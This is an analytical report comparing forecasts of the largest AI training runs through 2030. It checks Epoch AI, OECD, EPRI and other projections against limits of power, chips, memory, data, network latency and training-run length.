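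The continued-progress scenario comes closest to the trend figures in the Safety Report. The case for it depends partly on money companies have already committed. The paper cites a projection that the five highest-spending US technology companies would invest $736 billion over 2025 and 2026, although some of that pays for serving customers rather than training.

In support of a slowdown, Hobbs and colleagues point to the compute each new model needs, citing OpenAI staff for the claim that every generation of GPT models uses about 100 times as much as the one before. Two such steps from GPT-4 would reach the 10,000-fold figure. GPT-5 fits that pattern poorly, since Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5.

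The OECD paper also covers the compute used to train models to reason step by step, which has grown faster than total training compute. This can't last, because reasoning compute is part of the total. Hobbs and colleagues expect the faster growth to end in 2026, after which reasoning compute would grow no faster than the total, at 4x a year. They put its recent growth at 10x a year, but the evidence they cite suggests a much faster rate. OpenAI claimed a tenfold increase between its reasoning models o1 and o3, which were released four months apart, and at that pace the compute would grow a thousandfold in a year. The faster reasoning compute has grown, the sooner its growth must slow to the general rate, so a projection to 2030 should not extend the recent rate.

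Like the Safety Report's supplement, the OECD paper states that current trends could continue to 2030 and allow training runs with 10,000 times GPT-4's total compute. It also projects that power will start to limit growth around 2030, when the largest run might need about 6 gigawatts. For comparison, it estimates that all US data centres now use around 20 gigawatts.

This agreement adds little evidence. Hobbs and colleagues took the 10,000 figure from the same 2024 feasibility study by Epoch AI. The groups also worked together. The OECD report acknowledges input from Bengio and both lead writers of the 2026 Safety Report, and the Safety Report adopted the OECD scenarios. If Epoch's study is wrong about 2030, both assessments will be wrong in the same direction.

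## What do independent trend extrapolations say about 2030?

Epoch AI's 2024 feasibility study estimated how large a training run could be in 2030. Its September 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, forecasts how large one will be if growth continues. It puts the largest models of 2030 at 1,000 times the training compute of the leading models of 2025. Other forecasters have based their projections on supercomputers, chip factories or counts of models. Their figures don't come from the assessment reports, but they share data and growth rates with Epoch AI and with one another.

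### The trend as the default

Epoch AI's analysts by default extrapolate past growth in training compute, investment, data, hardware and power. For training compute, they reuse Epoch's model estimates and its growth rate of 4x to 5x a year. They defend the method by pointing out that the trend up to 2020 would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 fairly well. They also argue that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, didn't change the trend, so a new invention is unlikely to change it in the next five years.

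The argument that developers can fund this growth is somewhat circular, because more compute makes models better, better models earn more, and higher earnings justify buying more compute. Revenue at the leading developers had been growing 2x to 3x a year. At that rate, it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, roughly enough to match the spending. This could go on for years, but one disappointing generation of models might end it. The evidence for the forecast is firmer until 2028, because developers and chipmakers already had spending plans that fit the trend up to then.

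Epoch's analysts doubt that demand for inference, which means running finished models for users, will draw chips away from training, because companies can substitute one kind of compute for the other. On their evidence, using ten times as much training compute reduces the inference compute needed for the same quality by about nine-tenths. A company that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could therefore get the same results with 10 units of each, cutting its total from 101 units to 20. If companies follow this logic, they will increase training and inference compute together.

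The 1,000-fold figure is consistent with the growth rate. A thousandfold increase takes 4.3 years at 5x a year and 5.0 years at 4x, so counting from September 2025, compute would reach that level between January and September 2030. The analysts also give an absolute size for the largest run, 1e29 FLOP. Dividing by 1,000 gives a baseline of 1e26 FLOP, which is low for the leading models of 2025. The largest 2025 model in Clancy and Naugle's sample used 5e26 FLOP, and a run of 1e29 would be only 200 times larger. The two figures are consistent if "leading models" means typical frontier models and not the single largest. The 1e29 figure is easier to check because it doesn't depend on the baseline. It also matches Epoch AI's accompanying summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which puts the 2030 models at thousands of times GPT-4's compute. By Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, 1e29 FLOP is about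 4,800 times as much.

A cluster for such a run would cost about $200 billion, nearly 1% of the United States' current annual output, and the run would need about 10 gigawatts of power. The hardware would be used for other work afterwards, so with its cost spread over its useful life, developing a single model would cost billions of dollars.

Epoch AI gives no probability range for the 1,000-fold figure. It names events that might break the trend, such as a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, or a shortage of chips or power. Automated AI research could also push growth above the trend. Even without any of these, the stated growth rates give a wide range, from about a 390-fold increase by the start of 2030 at 4x a year to about 5,000-fold by the end of 2030 at 5x.

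Google DeepMind is one of the developers whose spending the forecast covers. Epoch states that the conclusions are its authors' own, and it had already published the same growth rate in 2024.

### The largest supercomputer of 2030

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, extrapolated machines instead of models. They gathered public data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Each stood on a single campus and had at least 1% of the speed of the fastest system when it started up. They fitted growth lines to the 57 that ranked in the top 10 by 16-bit speed at that point. For the projection, they took the leading machine of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, and multiplied each of its characteristics by the matching annual rate:

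| Measure | Colossus, March 2025 | Annual growth (90% interval) | Leading machine, June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at 16-bit precision | 2.0e20 FLOP/s | 2.5x (2.4x to 2.7x) | 2e22 FLOP/s |
| AI chips | 200,000 | 1.6x (1.5x to 1.8x) | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | 1.9x (1.8x to 2.1x) | $200 billion |
| Power | 300 megawatts | 2.0x (1.6x to 2.2x) | 9 gigawatts |

The power figure fits the paper's more exact growth rate, a doubling every 13 months. Doubling every year would give a higher figure, turning 300 megawatts into 11 gigawatts by June 2030.

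The team calls its method simplistic and gives no interval for 2030. Extrapolating its interval for annual growth in speed gives 2.0e22 to 3.6e22 FLOP/s, but the choice of starting machine matters more. The leading system in June 2024 was a Meta cluster at 2.4e19 FLOP/s, and nine months later Colossus was eight times as fast. Growth of 2.5x a year from the Meta cluster would give 6e21 FLOP/s in June 2030, less than a third of the published figure. The dataset also covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the true leader in March 2025 may have been an unannounced machine.

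Pilz and colleagues don't say how large a model their 2030 machine could train. At 40% utilisation, the value they use elsewhere in the paper, a run of 100 days would give:

2e22 × 0.40 × (100 × 86,400) ≈ 6.9e28 FLOP

A 60-day run, close to the two months that Epoch cites for recent frontier models, would give 4.1e28 FLOP. Reaching Epoch's 1e29 would take 145 days. Training at 8-bit precision could shorten that, because a chip such as the H100 has a peak speed twice as high at 8 bits as at 16.

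The result is close to Epoch's forecast but assumes much slower growth. With the length of the run held fixed, training compute would rise only as fast as the machines' computing power, at 2.5x a year. The calculation still ends near 1e29 because it starts from the 6.8e26 FLOP that Colossus could have produced in 100 days, almost seven times the baseline implied by *AI in 2030*.

It also assumes that a single training run uses the entire supercomputer. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned supercomputers had about ten times the speed that the largest known training runs required. If that ratio held, the largest run of 2030 would be nearer 7e27 FLOP. The ratio may already be out of date, because training the largest 2025 model in Clancy and Naugle's sample would have used all of Colossus for 73 days.

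To reconcile growth in machines with growth in training compute, Pilz and colleagues look at company-owned systems and count each one's speed at its fastest precision. These systems sped up 3.0x a year, while training runs grew 1.4x longer:

3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2

That agrees with Epoch's rate for frontier models since 2018. It can't continue in the same way, because the largest runs would last 16 months by 2030, and a rival that started a shorter run later, with better chips and methods, could overtake them. If runs stop lengthening, keeping up this rate would require machines to speed up faster than they have so far, or developers to combine several of them. This is a problem for *AI in 2030*, which expects run lengths to level off but still forecasts growth of 4x to 5x a year. However, it also expects developers to spread training across several data centres, which would supply some of the missing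 speed.

The two forecasts give similar cost and power figures, but this is weak confirmation because the forecasts are not fully independent. The supercomputer paper lists Epoch AI as an affiliation for three of its four authors, and *AI in 2030* cites their work.

### From chip production to one company's compute

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. For that scenario, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated how many chips the industry could make and how many of them the leading developer would control.

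He starts with chip quality. Epoch's historical trend has performance for a given area of chip improving 1.35x a year, and Dean finds that Nvidia's planned products fit it. Production is harder to forecast, because a finished AI chip needs advanced packaging, which connects the processor to its memory, and a type of fast memory that few companies make. Suppliers of both were planning for growth of about 1.6x a year. Dean expects them to beat those plans and double their raw capacity each year, but he then takes some of the gain away because newer designs are harder to manufacture. That leaves 1.65x a year. Quality and production together give:

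1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.2

Dean rounds this to 2.25x a year. The world's stock of AI chips would then rise from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

The next step is the leading company's share. Dean uses OpenAI as the example and expects it to go from about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024 to 20% three years later. He puts the growth in share at 1.5x a year, so the company's own compute grows by:

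2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4

Over three years that is a fortyfold increase. Dean expects compute for training runs to grow more slowly, by a little more than 20-fold over the same period, or about 2.7x a year, because he expects the company to shift towards experiments, synthetic data and automated research. He considers that part of the forecast much more dependent on the *AI 2027* story than the estimates of chip production and company shares are.

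Dean's forecast ends in December 2027, and extending the 3.4x rate to 2030 would be a mistake. If the leading company's share kept growing 1.5x a year, it would reach 68% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2030 and all of it a year later. Dean also expects growth in chip production to slow to about 1.25x a year after 2027, when the capacity of the most advanced factories begins to limit AI chip production.

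The first year has gone faster than he forecast. OpenAI's compute grew 4.4x, from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Both figures are estimates converted from OpenAI's reported power capacity. Leading developers could still gain a larger share of the world's AI compute, most of which probably goes to other work, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

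Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, extends the AI Futures Project's work to the end of the decade and projects slower growth. It measures AI compute by the power capacity of data centres. It cites an AI Futures Project estimate of 435 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, but forecasts about 370 by 2031, up from 30 at the start of 2026. Annual growth would fall from around 2.2x today to 1.25x in 2031, mainly because of a shortage of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips.

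As a check on its total, the forecast includes an estimate of about 700 of these machines by 2031, enough in theory to make chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts from 2026 onwards. AI would need roughly 40% of that capacity to reach the forecast total. That is physically possible, but phones and other computers need the same machines.

Europe 2031 gives world and regional totals but no growth rate for a leading developer. A company with 5% of the 2031 world total would have about 18 gigawatts, twice what the supercomputer projected by Pilz and colleagues would need. Slower growth in the world's stock of AI compute wouldn't by itself rule out a training run of that size, as long as one company could bring enough of its chips together. Gigawatts are also an imperfect measure of computing speed. China has 11.5% of the world's AI compute in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because its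 chips do less computation for the same electricity.

### Turning growth into a number of models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate how many models will exceed regulators' compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They project the total compute available for AI and set aside 40% of it for training released models in 2025 and 2026, then 30% in 2027 and 2028. They assume that each year's largest model takes between 5% and 50% of the training total, and divide the rest among bands of models grouped by size. In past data, models ten times as large received, as a group, about ten times as much compute, so around 90% of the total went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. A program then fills each band with randomly chosen models until its compute runs out, and repeats this 1,000 times.

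As an invented example, suppose developers use 5e27 FLOP for training in one year, and the largest model uses 1e27. Models between 1e26 and 1e27 then account for 90% of the total, or 4.5e27. If they average 4e26 each, there are about 11 of them. Once total compute has grown tenfold, the largest model uses 1e28, and there are again about 11 models within a factor of ten of it. There are also about 11 between 1e26 and 1e27, so 22 new models a year now exceed 1e26. The annual count has only doubled while compute has grown tenfold, which takes roughly 20 months at about 4x a year.

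For the growth in total compute, Kumar and Manning combine two rates. One is the 6.3x a year at which total training compute grew in Epoch's database from 2017 to 2023. The other is Dean's 3.4x, to which they give three times the weight:

(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1

They call the weighting subjective, but a larger problem is that they describe the 3.4x as growth in compute for all AI workloads. Dean's figure is for the leading company alone. His rate for the world is 2.25x, which would lower the average to 3.3x. Since Dean expects several top developers to gain share, the right figure for the companies that train most frontier models may lie between those two rates.

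Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) begins with the largest training run instead of total compute. In its median scenario, spending on the cluster for that run grows about 3x a year, the speed that a dollar buys grows 1.3x, and the run gets 13% longer:

3 × 1.3 × 1.13 ≈ 4.4

This is close to the 4.6x a year the analysts give for the scenario. They then assume that the year's other models are distributed below the largest one as in past data, and that the number of notable models grows 18% a year. From this they count how many models exceed the threshold.

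The median scenario has a $200 billion cluster in 2030, the same cost as in the other two Epoch-linked forecasts. The first version had a cluster of about $300 billion, but the analysts lowered the figure after finding that all the projected training runs together would need an unreasonable amount of power. So although Epoch describes the scenario as a plain extrapolation, some of the agreement on $200 billion comes from a judgement about what is feasible.

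Epoch considers its other two scenarios plausible extremes. In the conservative one, AI progress disappoints and spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion. In the aggressive one, investors expect widespread automation and the largest cluster costs $1 trillion.

The two studies can be compared at the same dates if Epoch's "by 2028" means the start of that year, as it does for the years where Epoch spells this out. The figures are cumulative counts of models above 1e26 FLOP:

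| Date | Epoch AI, median | Epoch AI, conservative to aggressive | Kumar and Manning, median | Kumar and Manning, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 10 | not given | 7 | 3 to 11 |
| End of 2026 | about 30 | about 10 to 80 | 24 | 12 to 38 |
| End of 2027 | 80 | not given | 47 | 27 to 81 |
| End of 2028 | not given | not given | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| End of 2029 | 235 | 61 to 528 | not given | not given |

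The medians are close at the end of 2026, but a year later Epoch's is 1.7 times Kumar and Manning's and almost at the top of their interval. The growth rates explain only part of this gap, because growing 4.6x a year instead of 4.1x gives 1.4 times as much compute after three years, and the count rises more slowly than compute. More of the gap probably comes from how each team divides compute among models and from Kumar and Manning's cut in the training share in 2027. In Epoch's tests, the spread of compute across models and the total number of models affected the count more than investment did.

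For the same reason, model counts are a poor test of how fast the largest runs are growing. Epoch's aggressive scenario has 33 times as much investment in the largest cluster as the conservative one, and many more models, yet it produces fewer than nine times as many models above 1e26 FLOP. The count could be close to either study's median even if the largest run of 2030 fell well short of 1e29 FLOP.

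Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their 90% intervals. They regard this as considerable evidence for the forecast. But the test is lenient because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023 and some of the intervals are wide, such as 36 to 128 for the number of models above 1e23 FLOP in 2023.

Both studies also count only notable models, so their projections may be too low, especially for thresholds far below the largest training run. Epoch AI warns that for thresholds two to three orders of magnitude below the largest run, the true number of models could be four or more times its projection. If the largest run reaches 1e29 FLOP in 2030, the 1e26 threshold will be three orders of magnitude below it, and the number of models above that threshold could be closer to 1,000 than to the projected 235.

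## Could power, chips, data and networks support growth to 2030?

In August 2024 Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, and the assessment reports still rely on that estimate. For most resources, Epoch projected the supply to 2030, assumed how much of it one developer could gather for a single run, and converted that amount into FLOP. A run has to fit within every limit, so the tightest one sets the maximum.

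| Limit | What one run could draw on in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency (unavoidable delays) | at least 290 to 440 microseconds per layer | 3e30 to 1e32 |

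The ranges are 80% intervals from a simulation that repeatedly draws the uncertain inputs at random. The analysts linked some inputs, so a draw with fast growth in chip production usually has fast growth in power supply too.

The 2e29 figure is a middle estimate that falls inside the ranges for power, chips and data. It is not a safe minimum, because the low end of the range for a single campus is 20 times smaller. The analysts expected power to run short first and chips next, and they were least certain about data.

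### How much power the run would need

The power calculation starts from the 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B. Each chip draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server and the network roughly double that, and cooling and power distribution add another 20%, so Epoch AI counts 1,700 watts per chip:

16,000 × 1,700 W ≈ 27 MW

Six years of growth at 4.1x a year from Llama's release in July 2024 multiplies compute by about 5,000. Power would rise much less. The energy efficiency of AI chips had improved 1.28x a year since 2010, which would give roughly a fourfold gain by 2030. Training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers would about double the operations per watt. Runs had also been getting 20% longer each year, and a run three times as long needs only a third of the power at any moment. Together:

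4 × 2 × 3 = 24

5,000 / 24 × 27 MW ≈ 5.6 GW

The analysts round this to 6 GW. The figure depends heavily on the length of the run, which they assume is 216 days, three times Llama's 72. If runs stayed at 72 days, the same arithmetic would give about 17 GW. The analysts estimate that a 5 GW campus would have to train for more than 300 days to reach 2e29 FLOP. In 100 days it would reach 7e28 FLOP.

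A year later, EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the Electric Power Research Institute prepared with Epoch AI, forecast that the largest run of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW. This is the origin of the range in the 2026 Safety Report. The forecast has training compute growing 4.2x a year, energy efficiency improving by 33% to 52%, and runs lengthening by only 10% to 20%. With the middle of each range:

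4.2 / (1.42 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6

Power for the largest run therefore grows about 2.6x a year, with a range of 2.2x to 2.9x. Starting from around 100 MW in early 2025, the low and high rates lead to 4 and 16 GW at about the start of 2030. If growth continued at those rates, the range would be roughly 9 to 46 GW by the end of that year.

xAI's Grok 3 gives an idea of how the savings have worked in practice. It used about ten times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, on a cluster that drew between five and six times as much power. Both developers used H100s, so better chips contributed nothing. Most of the saving came from time, because xAI may have trained for around 120 days.

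The forecast of 4 to 16 GW describes demand, and power companies may not be able to meet it. Epoch AI did not model supply bottlenecks in detail and warns that the upper end may not be feasible. EPRI considers it unclear whether anyone could supply a 10 GW run by 2030, even across several sites. The 2025 Safety Report's range of 1 to 5 GW came from the older study's estimate of what one campus could supply, so the higher range in the 2026 edition is not evidence that more electricity had become available.

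### Where the power could come from

The 2024 estimate for a single campus rested mostly on plans. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the press had reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering a 5 GW site. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility company, said that suitable sites for 1 GW existed but that finding one for 5 GW would be hard.

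A developer can get around local limits by training across several data centres. To estimate the power available that way, Epoch AI took US data-centre capacity of about 40 GW in 2024 and let it grow 15% a year, to about 90 GW in 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would need 60 GW of that, which leaves 30 GW for AI. The analysts gave the best-supplied company a third of the remainder and assumed that it could put 80% of its share into one run:

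30 GW × 0.33 × 0.80 ≈ 8 GW

The 30 GW figure is the difference between two much larger numbers, so small changes in the growth rate change it substantially. If nothing else changed, about 12 GW would remain for AI if total capacity grew 10% a year, and about 60 GW if it grew 20%.

Later forecasts are mostly higher. EPRI put US capacity for AI at 5 GW in 2025 and said it could pass 50 GW by 2030. That would raise the 8 GW above to about 13 GW. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centres of all kinds will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, and its range of demand is 60% above the institute's earlier scenarios. Those scenarios include announced projects, some of which may never open.

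The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, is more cautious. In 2026 it projected that the electricity use of AI-focused data centres worldwide would triple between 2025 and 2030, an average of 1.25x a year, after growing 50% in 2025. EPRI's figures for AI capacity imply growth of 1.6x a year. Electricity use and capacity are different measures, but under either forecast the largest training run would have to take a growing share of the total. On EPRI's figures, that share would rise from about 1% of the world's AI capacity in 2025 to between 4% and 16% in 2030.

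Time is a bigger obstacle than money to expanding the power supply. Builders can finish a gas or solar plant in under two years, but a transmission line takes about ten, and new power projects in the US were waiting an average of five years for permission to connect to the grid. Epoch AI estimated that paying for new gas plants and their fuel would add about 20% to the cost of a developer's H100s. By 2030 the addition would be about 40%, because computing gets cheaper faster than it gets more energy-efficient.

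Some developers have built gas plants beside their data centres to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but the IEA's evidence from 2026 makes this a less dependable option. xAI ran its Colossus machine partly on mobile generators because the local grid couldn't supply enough power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. Orders for gas turbines have since risen, by 70% in 2025, and manufacturers can't keep up. Demand from AI data centres can also swing by more than half their rated capacity within a second, so a reliable on-site plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the load it serves. A 6 GW training run would therefore need about 8 to 10 GW of generators. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas by 2030, but only about a fifth of the US projects it tracks by satellite had begun clearing land or building.

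Electrical transformers are also in short supply, and the number of applications is slowing grid approvals, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency concludes that bottlenecks have made the fastest near-term scenarios less likely. It sees more room for growth once manufacturers have expanded, but that would come after 2030, when the projections end.

### The largest data centres so far

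Construction has stayed ahead of what the 2024 estimate requires. The table shows the record sites that Epoch AI listed in June 2026 and the largest training run each could complete in six months. The last column assumes 8-bit training at 40% utilisation, with the whole site training one model.

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents | Possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 1.0e28 |
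| July 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 1.1 million | 1.4e28 |
| October 2027, planned | Goodnight (Google DeepMind) | 2.0 million | 2.5e28 |
| November 2027, planned | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million | 4.4e28 |
| January 2028, planned | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million | 4.7e28 |

Colossus 2 was still a projection when Epoch published the list. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* described it as the world's largest AI data centre.

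If training compute grew 4.1x a year from Llama 3.1 405B, it would reach about 5e27 FLOP in January 2028. If Meta opens Hyperion on time, the site could train a model with roughly nine times that much compute. A six-month training run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 16 million H100-equivalents, more than four times Hyperion's planned capacity, so developers would have to build much larger sites by 2030 or connect several.

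The planned sites fall behind the recent pace of growth. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year, but it would grow only 2.2x a year from Colossus 2 to Hyperion. The slowdown may appear because companies haven't announced all their plans, since the largest sites can go from empty land to operation in under two years.

The estimate of 6 GW is weaker on power per chip. OpenAI planned 1.2 GW for its site in Abilene, Texas, which Epoch AI expected to reach about a million H100-equivalents in November 2026. That is 1,200 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1,700 for an actual H100. At 1,200 watts each, 16 million H100-equivalents would draw 19 GW. The 6 GW estimate assumes chips that need only about a third as much power per H100-equivalent, and hardware makers have three or four years to produce them. If efficiency improves 33% a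 year, EPRI's low assumption, chips would come close to that level.

### Chips and memory

In the 2024 study, Epoch AI expected the number of AI processors produced to grow 30% to 100% a year and the speed of each to rise 44% a year. Advanced packaging and fast memory limit production growth, as they do in Dean's forecast for the AI Futures Project. In the middle projection, one developer would have 100 million H100-equivalents for training, enough for 9e29 FLOP. A run of 2e29 FLOP would need far fewer. Epoch AI calculated that if one company could obtain a fifth of the world's AI chips, the worldwide total needed for that run would be about 100 million H100-equivalents.

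Chip makers had delivered AI chips equal to roughly 15 million H100s by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The total would need to grow 1.6x a year to reach 100 million by the end of 2029. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google TPUs equal to 2 million H100s. In 2024, analysts had expected shipments of 1.5 to 2 million H100s for that whole year.

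The study was more optimistic about chip use, assuming that 80% of developers' chips would be free for training new models. Its reasoning was that training this year's models takes four times as much compute as training last year's, while last year's models are only used to answer users. In 2025, however, power for AI was split about equally between training, experiments and answering users, according to Epoch AI. If only a third of a developer's chips went to the largest run, the middle projection would fall from 9e29 to about 4e29 FLOP, which is still twice the on-trend figure.

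Memory is the stronger reason for doubt. In 2024, makers of the fast memory used in AI chips had nearly sold out until 2026, and forecasts were for production or demand to grow 45% to 60% a year. The IEA reported in 2026 that a new shortage had developed within six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027.

A shortage shows that buyers want more than makers can supply, but output may still be growing quickly. If the memory supply grows 60% a year and each chip gets 44% faster without needing more memory, total computing power still grows:

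1.60 × 1.44 ≈ 2.3

With 45% growth in memory, the rate is 2.1x. Both rates are above the 1.6x that a run of 2e29 requires, although newer chips tend to carry more memory, which would lower both rates. In 2024, 2 million H100s would have taken about 5% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, so there was plenty of room to produce more processors. Dean expects that room to run out after 2027.

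### Data

How much data a run needs depends on the balance between the size of the model and the amount of text. Epoch AI uses the "Chinchilla" rule, named after a DeepMind model from 2022, which prescribes about 20 training tokens for each parameter. Because a larger model should also see more data, compute rises with the square of the dataset. The analysts estimate that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text once duplicates are gone. A model to match would have 25 trillion parameters:

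6 × 2.5e13 × 5e14 ≈ 8e28 FLOP

The headline estimate, a training run of 2e29 FLOP, would need about 820 trillion tokens. That is more than all the text on the indexed web in 2024 and slightly more than the roughly 750 trillion tokens the analysts expected by 2030, so text alone would not quite be enough.

The rest would have to come from images and video. The internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. The analysts' central guess is that each image or second of video is equivalent to 22 tokens of text, which would add around 400 trillion tokens. But their range runs from 2 to 290 tokens, and they are unsure how much pictures help a model to reason. This uncertainty explains most of the width of the range for data, since a factor of 50 in tokens becomes a factor of about 2,500 in compute.

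Estimates of the data supply also depend on how much low-quality text they include. The Safety Report's estimate of 10 trillion tokens counts only high-quality text, while the 500 trillion figure includes nearly all text. The 2024 study cuts the stock to a fifth to account for quality, then assumes developers can train on the remainder five times, so the two adjustments cancel. This is reasonable if a model learns almost as much from the fifth pass over the text as from the first.

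Mixture-of-experts models could use up the data sooner. They do less arithmetic per token for their size, so the same text might support a run ten times smaller or less. The analysts left this out because researchers didn't understand well how such models scale. They also left out the option of training a larger model on less data than the rule prescribes, which could allow a larger run on the same text but with a smaller gain for each FLOP.

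Developers can also generate data with an existing model. In the study's example, the new model is trained with ten times the compute of the generator, and so has about 3.2 times (the square root of 10) as many parameters. If the generator has N parameters, it uses 2N FLOP to write a token. Having it reason step by step raises the quality to the level the new model needs but takes ten times as much compute, or 20N FLOP per token. Training the new model on that token takes 6 × 3.2N, or about 19N FLOP. Generating the data therefore takes about as much compute as training on it, so the total roughly doubles.

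Synthetic data would be an affordable solution if it worked for every subject. In 2024 nobody had shown that it did at the scale of a frontier model, and the analysts excluded it from their range.

### Networks and the 2e28 limit

Adding chips speeds up training only while they can share their results fast enough. Training processes data in batches and updates the model's parameters after each one, so the batches have to run in order, as do the layers within each batch. Each step adds a small delay, or latency, that extra chips can't remove.

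Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* expresses the resulting limit as:

4 × layers × delay ≤ (training time × batch size) / (20 × parameters)

The right-hand side is the time available for each batch, given 20 tokens per parameter. The left-hand side is the least time a batch can take, with two matrix multiplications per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. For a three-month run with 120 layers, delays of 9 microseconds and batches of 4 million tokens, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take:

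6 × 4e14 × 8e15 ≈ 2e31 FLOP

This is the "latency wall". It is about 100 times larger than the run that the 2024 study expects for 2030.

Efficiency begins to fall much earlier. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) used a theoretical model of very large clusters and found that utilisation drops significantly above about 1e28 FLOP for a three-month run. Epoch AI's summary of the work gives 2e28. The cause is the time spent moving data within and between chips. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations, but the chip reads and writes only about 3d² numbers. Spreading the work over more chips gives each one smaller matrices. Halving d cuts the arithmetic eightfold but the memory traffic only fourfold, so eventually the chips spend more time moving numbers than calculating with them.

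A run of 2e29 FLOP is ten times larger than the 2e28 threshold, but the two estimates are compatible because runs above the threshold become less efficient yet remain possible up to the latency wall. The threshold also assumes three months of training, while the power calculation assumes about seven months. Running the same cluster for 216 days instead of 90 would alone raise the threshold to about 5e28 FLOP.

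Larger batches or faster connections could each raise the threshold above 2e29. With larger batches, developers can divide the work among more chips without making each piece too small, although beyond some size, increasing the batch further brings little benefit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the useful batch size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. A separate study published a few days earlier found faster growth, which would raise the threshold from 2e28 to about 3e30, according to Epoch AI. Specialised high-speed connections already on sale in 2024 could raise it to around 1e30.

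If neither works as well as hoped, the run becomes more expensive. The 2024 study assumes about 40% utilisation. At 20%, the same run would need twice as many chips and about 11 GW instead of 6. The study's range for latency doesn't include this loss, and Epoch AI says in a note that it expects memory traffic to become a problem before latency does. Faster chips may make the problem worse. The H100 reaches the threshold at a smaller scale than its predecessor, the A100, because its arithmetic speed improved more than its memory and network connections.

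Nobody can test the 2e28 FLOP threshold without a cluster of millions of chips. The largest 2025 model in Clancy and Naugle's sample used 5e26 FLOP, a fortieth of that amount. If training compute grows 4x to 5x a year, the largest runs would reach the threshold in late 2027 or early 2028.

Training across distant sites adds delays, but the 2024 study finds these manageable. On an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop linking the main US data-centre regions, each update would spend about 110 milliseconds in transit. That still allows 240 million updates in 300 days, enough for a run of about 6e31 FLOP. Bandwidth, the amount of data the links can carry per second, is the tighter limit. With one 2024-era switch, sharing an update for a model of 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds, and the largest run would be 3e28 FLOP. Using many newer switches on each link would raise that to between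 3e29 and 2e31 FLOP. Google has already trained Gemini models across data centres in separate metropolitan areas, as EPRI reports, though at a much smaller scale.

### Feasible does not mean funded

Epoch AI estimated that the chips for a three-month training run of 2e29 FLOP would cost about $200 billion, or roughly half that if the run lasted six months. It thought it plausible that companies would spend that much, but its judgement that the run is "likely" feasible is not an estimate of the probability that anyone will carry it out.

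## What could slow the growth before 2030?

Part of the past growth in training compute came from longer training runs, and part from frontier developers taking a rising share of the world's AI chips. Neither trend can continue indefinitely, and both could reach a limit before 2030 even if there is enough power, chips and data. Growth would then have to come from building more computing capacity, which costs more each year.

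### Training runs can't keep getting longer

Since 2020, the training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4x a year (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x), according to Epoch AI's fit to 38 models. A longer run gets more computation from the same chips, but it also commits the developer to the chips and methods available at the start, so a rival that starts later can overtake it.

Epoch's model of this trade-off fixes the finishing date and asks how long beforehand the developer should start. If a run lasts L years, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, then the useful compute that each dollar buys is proportional to:

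L × e^(−gL)

The first factor is the time the chips spend working. The second is the penalty for starting L years before the finish. The product is largest when L equals 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become 3x more efficient each year and that a dollar of hardware buys 1.35x more computing:

g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40

L = 1/1.40 years ≈ 8.6 months

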